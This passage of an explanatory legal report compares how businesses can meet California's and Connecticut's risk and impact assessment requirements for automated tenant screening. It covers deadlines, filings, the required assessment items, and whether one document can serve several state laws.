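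Both answers are correct because they address different questions. Kegler Brown's is about how many assessments a business has to write, and section 7156(b) does allow one document to serve several laws. The JD Supra article is about whether that document meets California's requirements without changes. It usually does not because, as Clark Hill's *How to Craft a California Compliant Data Privacy Risk Assessment* explains, California covers the same general categories as other states but is "more detailed and demanding".

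BCLP describes a stricter rule than the clause sets. BCLP says a business may be able to use an assessment from Europe or another state so long as it "also satisfies" California's requirements, but the clause also lets a business use an assessment that does not satisfy them if it adds a supplement. Alston & Bird (2026) describe both options and advise businesses to check whether existing work, including European data protection impact assessments, meets the new requirements or needs additions.

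### Deadlines and filings

Section 7156(b) helps a business meet only the requirements of section 7152. The rules on who takes part in the assessment, when the business must complete it, and what the business must file still apply. Employees whose jobs involve the processing must therefore contribute, even if the business starts with a finished document from another state.

A business must complete the assessment before it starts the processing. If the processing started before 2026 and has continued since, the business has until 31 December 2027. It must then review the assessment at least every three years, whereas Colorado requires an annual update for profiling like the rental company's.

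A business must update its assessment as soon as feasible after a material change, and within 45 days at most. A change is material if it creates or increases negative impacts or makes the safeguards less effective. *Risk Assessment Regulations*, a CPPA fact sheet for the public, described a stricter earlier draft that would have required an update immediately after an important change. Businesses must keep every version for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer.

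The first filing is due on 1 April 2028 and covers assessments from 2026 and 2027. According to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), it consists of an attestation and a summary. The summary gives the number of assessments for each type of activity and the categories of personal information involved. The business keeps the full report but must hand it over within 30 days if the agency or the attorney general asks for it. The agency chose that period to match Colorado's.

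A senior executive responsible for the assessments must attest that the business conducted them and declare, under penalty of perjury, that the information in the filing is true. Some commenters feared that this would discourage qualified people from running privacy programs, and asked the CPPA to add "to the best of [the individual's] knowledge". The agency refused, saying the declaration was necessary to ensure truthful information. An executive whose company relies on another state's assessment therefore has good reason to check that someone has added the missing items.

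The rental company has an earlier deadline for part of this work. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must tell consumers about it before using it, and explain in plain language how it processes their information and what kind of output it produces. The company therefore needs to understand its program's logic by then, even if its risk assessment is not due until the end of 2027.

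## Connecticut and the argument over one assessment or two

Connecticut is a good test of whether companies need two assessments, because its legislature put both in the same section of the state's privacy act. Governor Ned Lamont signed the amending bill, SB 1295, on 25 June 2025, according to Byte Back's *Connecticut Enacts Significant Amendments to State's Data Privacy Law* (2025). The bill kept the existing data protection assessment, which closely resembles Virginia's, and added an impact assessment for profiling used in important decisions.

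### Who needs the new assessment

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025), the enacted text of SB 1295, rewrites section 42-522 of the state's statutes. A controller must now conduct an impact assessment if it profiles people to make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. That means a decision to provide or deny financial services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment opportunities or health care.

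The rental company needs an assessment because its scores determine who gets an apartment. In California, it could avoid the assessment by having a trained employee review every low score. This would probably not work in Connecticut, where the duty covers profiling "for the purposes of making a decision", whether or not the decision is automated.

The legislature narrowed the duty before passing the bill. In *Amended Data Privacy Expansion Adopted*, the Connecticut business association CBIA welcomed the removal of "essential goods and services" from the list of decisions. Employment is still on the list but adds little to the duty, because the act excludes people acting in an employment context and exempts data about job applicants.

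Small companies may need the assessment too. Since July 2026 the act has applied to companies with the data of 35,000 consumers, down from 100,000. It also applies to companies of any size that offer personal data for sale or process sensitive data for anything beyond completing a payment. Sensitive data now includes Social Security numbers, so a landlord with a few dozen apartments who asks for them and scores applicants probably needs both assessments.

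The impact assessment duty covers processing activities "created or generated on or after August 1, 2026" and is not retroactive. If the rental company launched its program in 2024 and has not changed it, the company apparently does not need one. The answer is less clear if the company has since retrained the program or added a question to the form. Colorado's privacy rules treat a change that materially alters the risk as a new activity, but section 42-522 has no such rule. The comparison below assumes that the company started scoring Connecticut applicants in September 2026.

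### What the rental company must add

The controller must cover seven items in the impact assessment, as far as the information is "reasonably known by or available to" the controller. The list is close to the one in Colorado's repealed AI law, but it refers to a heightened risk of harm to consumers instead of algorithmic discrimination.

| Impact assessment item | In Connecticut's data protection assessment? | What the rental company must add to its Virginia-type document |
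|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended uses, context and benefits | Mostly | Little or nothing |
| Any heightened risk of harm, and the steps taken to reduce it | Yes | Steps against mistaken rejections and disparate impact |
| Main categories of input data, and the outputs | Only by implication | A description of the score |
| Personal data used to customise the profiling | No | The categories, if it adjusted the program using, say, its tenants' payment records |
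| Metrics used to evaluate performance and known limitations | No | Any figures it uses, and the weaknesses it knows about |
| Transparency measures | No | What it tells applicants about the scoring, and when |
| Monitoring after launch, and user safeguards | Safeguards only | How staff oversee the program and deal with problems |

The safeguards already in the company's document reduce the harm from a data breach but don't help an applicant the program wrongly rejects.

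The older assessment also has parts that the new impact assessment lacks. Most importantly, it requires weighing benefits against risks, which the new one only has to describe. So neither document would automatically satisfy the requirement for the other.

It is unclear how hard a company must look for the missing facts. In *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Kim (2025) asks whether "reasonably known by or available to" implies a duty to find out more through testing. If not, a company that has never measured its program's accuracy could leave the metrics out.

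Skipping tests for bias would still be risky. Under the same act, evidence of "proactive anti-bias testing", or of its absence, is relevant both to claims that a company broke state discrimination law and to the company's defense. The act also makes testing easier. To compare rejection rates between racial groups, the rental company would need data on race, which its form does not ask for. The act's other duties do not prevent the company from using such data internally to detect or correct bias if it meets several conditions, such as having no other effective way to find the bias and deleting the data afterwards.

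If a vendor runs the program on the company's behalf, the vendor must supply the information the company needs for both assessments.

### Can one document meet both duties?

The act does not directly specify whether a company needs one assessment or two. Subsection (e) lets "a single data protection assessment or impact assessment" cover a comparable set of similar processing operations. Under Kim's first reading, one assessment in total is enough for a set of similar activities. Under the second, a company can group similar activities within each type of assessment but still needs both a data protection assessment and an impact assessment.

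The second reading fits the history of the clause better. Before SB 1295, the clause mentioned only data protection assessments, and its purpose was to spare companies from assessing near-identical activities one by one. The official summary, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025), says the change extends the existing provisions to impact assessments. Law firms also distinguish the two duties. Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute* calls the new requirements "separate" from the old ones, and Epstein Becker Green's *Connecticut Overhauls Its Data Privacy Act* calls them "distinct".

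Nothing in section 42-522 forbids a company from meeting both duties in one document, and the attorney general enforces both. The rental company could therefore write a single document that weighs the benefits and risks and covers all seven impact assessment items, ideally with labels showing which parts belong to which assessment. It cannot safely write only the older assessment and rely on subsection (e) for the rest.

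### Assessments for other laws

Connecticut also has an equivalence clause, subsection (f), which accepts an assessment that a controller conducted to comply with "another applicable law or regulation" if it is "reasonably similar in scope and effect" to the one Connecticut would otherwise require. Unlike Virginia's, this clause names both kinds of assessment, so an impact assessment for an AI law can count if it is similar enough.

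The clause does not connect Connecticut's own two duties, because both come from the same section and neither is "another" law. Oddly, the rental company can offer Connecticut the assessment it wrote for Virginia, but a landlord that operates only in Connecticut cannot use the clause to count its data protection assessment as an impact assessment, even if its document is identical.

The Virginia document should satisfy the older duty, since the two states' requirements are almost the same. It would fail as an impact assessment if it is compared with each duty separately, which is the more sensible reading. A company might argue that the document satisfies the new duty too, because an accepted assessment meets "the requirements established in this section", and the section contains both duties. But that reading would excuse almost any company with a privacy assessment from another state from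 the new duty, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

The version with the company's Colorado supplement has a better chance, though it has little on monitoring. Unlike the privacy rules in Colorado and California, Connecticut's clause does not provide for supplementing an assessment, but the company can add the missing items anyway. It would then have a complete Connecticut assessment and would not need the clause.

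### What changed in 2026

The 2026 amendments to the privacy act do not seem to have changed the assessments. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026), also known as SB 4, changes definitions, consumer rights and some controller duties, but not section 42-522. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* (2026) reviews SB 4 and two companion bills, HB 5222 and HB 5563, and describes no change to the assessments.

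A separate AI law, SB 5, covers automated tools for hiring and other employment decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026), the law requires employers to notify applicants and employees from October 2027 but does not require bias audits or risk assessments. As in Colorado, employers will have to tell job applicants about a résumé-screening tool that no state law requires them to assess.

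SB 5 may still affect the assessments indirectly. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a "safe harbor program" that would give companies using AI some legal protection under the privacy act if they followed approved guidelines. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the enacted law presumes that participants comply with applicable data privacy laws. If that presumption extends to section 42-522, it could help a company whose assessment the attorney general considers inadequate, but it would not make one type of assessment count as the other.

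### The case for merging

Business groups argue that two assessments duplicate work, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection to Delaware's bill applies to Connecticut too. Section 42-522 uses the phrase "heightened risk of harm to a consumer" for both assessments, so the rental company would have to consider the same mistaken rejections and disparate impact twice.

If the company merged the two assessments, it would not have to repeat the purpose, benefits and risks, but it would still have to describe its metrics, its monitoring and what it tells applicants.

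How much money this would save is harder to judge. CBIA and other trade groups warned that the original bill would harm Connecticut's competitiveness, but they were objecting to the whole bill, which also brought many more companies under the act. Their warning is therefore weak evidence about the cost of a second assessment.

A better reason to merge the assessments is that separate documents can contradict each other. The rental company's privacy assessment lists early deletion of rejected applications as a safeguard. To monitor the program, however, the company may need to keep some of those applications to check whether people from certain groups are rejected more often. If the legal department writes one document and the engineers write the other, the company could promise in one to delete data that it relies on in the other. The attorney general can demand both. With a single document,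 the company would still face the conflict between privacy and monitoring, but it would be more likely to notice the conflict and decide how long to keep the data.

### The case for keeping them apart

One argument for separate assessments is that a system is different from a use of data. A landlord might use one scoring program both to choose tenants and to set deposits, or run the same application form through two programs. This was a good reason for a separate document under Colorado's 2024 law, which regulated AI systems. It is weaker in Connecticut because both of the state's assessments examine a use of data. The impact assessment covers profiling, which the act defines as a form of processing personal data.

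Another concern is that weighing privacy risks against benefits can miss bias and poor performance. For example, the rental company concludes in its existing document that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the main benefit is fewer unpaid rents. But the company has no figures on whether the score predicts who will pay, and if it doesn't, most of the benefit disappears.

This is a reason to require performance figures, but not to put them in a separate document, because the person weighing the benefits needs to see them. A separate document also does not guarantee better testing. Colorado's privacy rules already require fairness evaluations within a data protection assessment, while Connecticut's separate impact assessment requires only "any metrics used".

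Privacy law also does not cover AI systems that use no personal data. In Connecticut, personal data excludes publicly available information, such as government records, so a program that scored applicants only on public eviction records might have required neither assessment. SB 4 narrowed this gap from October 2026. Personal data that a company creates by combining public information with other personal data no longer counts as publicly available, so a program that matches eviction records to the names on application forms is now probably covered.

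A second assessment inside a privacy act does not solve this problem, because it has the same limits as the first, but a separate AI law could. Under Colorado's 2024 law, a system could be high-risk whether or not it processed personal data, but the state's 2026 replacement covers only technology that does.

The people who know the facts may also work in different departments. A privacy lawyer may know how long the company keeps applications but not how often the score is wrong. Separate documents let each department write about what it knows, but both departments can also do that in a single document. Unlike California's rules, section 42-522 does not require the employees involved in the processing to take part, so a Connecticut company could leave the whole document to its lawyers.

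The most serious objection to merging the assessments is that a weak document may be accepted in place of a strict one. The CPPA designed California's checklist to prevent this, but Connecticut's "reasonably similar" test could let a company overlook what its document lacks. A company can avoid this problem and still keep one file by checking the document for each required item.

### A shared core with annexes

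A middle option is to write the common facts once and attach a short annex for each law. Colorado's and California's privacy rules already allow something like this by letting businesses supplement an assessment, and Alston & Bird's advice on California leads to much the same result.

The rental company's core would cover the purpose of the scoring, the data, the program's logic and outputs, the benefits and risks, and the safeguards. The annexes could then contain:

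- **Colorado:** the people who contributed and signed, the benefits of automated over manual processing, and the yearly fairness evaluation;
- **California:** the minimum data the program needs, retention periods, the number of applicants, the decision to go ahead and the approvals;
- **Connecticut:** performance metrics, what the company tells applicants, and how it monitors the program.

Companies that offer online services to minors may need another annex. Connecticut has a separate impact assessment for profiling on those services, and the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research notes that this assessment leaves out performance metrics.

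This arrangement is tidy at first but harder to maintain, because Colorado and California set different update schedules and section 42-522 sets none. Suppose the company retrains its program and the new version wrongly rejects more applicants. For California, the company would have to correct the core within 45 days, even if Colorado's yearly update was months away, and keep the uncorrected version. It would then have to check that the other annexes still matched the core.

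The simplest solution is to follow the strictest review schedule in every state. The company would review more often than Connecticut requires, but this prevents it from giving one state a description of a program it no longer uses.

The company must also decide what to give each regulator. California's written report can leave out benefits and negative impacts, so giving the CPPA the whole core would exceed what its rules require. Putting information in one state's annex may not keep it from other states. Connecticut's attorney general can demand "any" data protection or impact assessment relevant to an investigation, and the section does not limit this to assessments written for Connecticut. In a discrimination investigation, the attorney general could therefore demand the fairness results in the Colorado annex.

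In return, Connecticut keeps assessments confidential and exempts them from its freedom of information law, and a company does not waive legal privilege by giving one to the attorney general. A court in another state might not follow Connecticut's rule on privilege, so a company with a shared document should keep its lawyers' advice in a separate file.

Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to see how companies combine assessments. The advice law firms publish does not show what their clients do. Connecticut's impact assessment duty is only four months old, and the documents are not public. Even California's first filings, due in April 2028, will not show whether a company wrote its assessments from scratch or adapted a document from another state.
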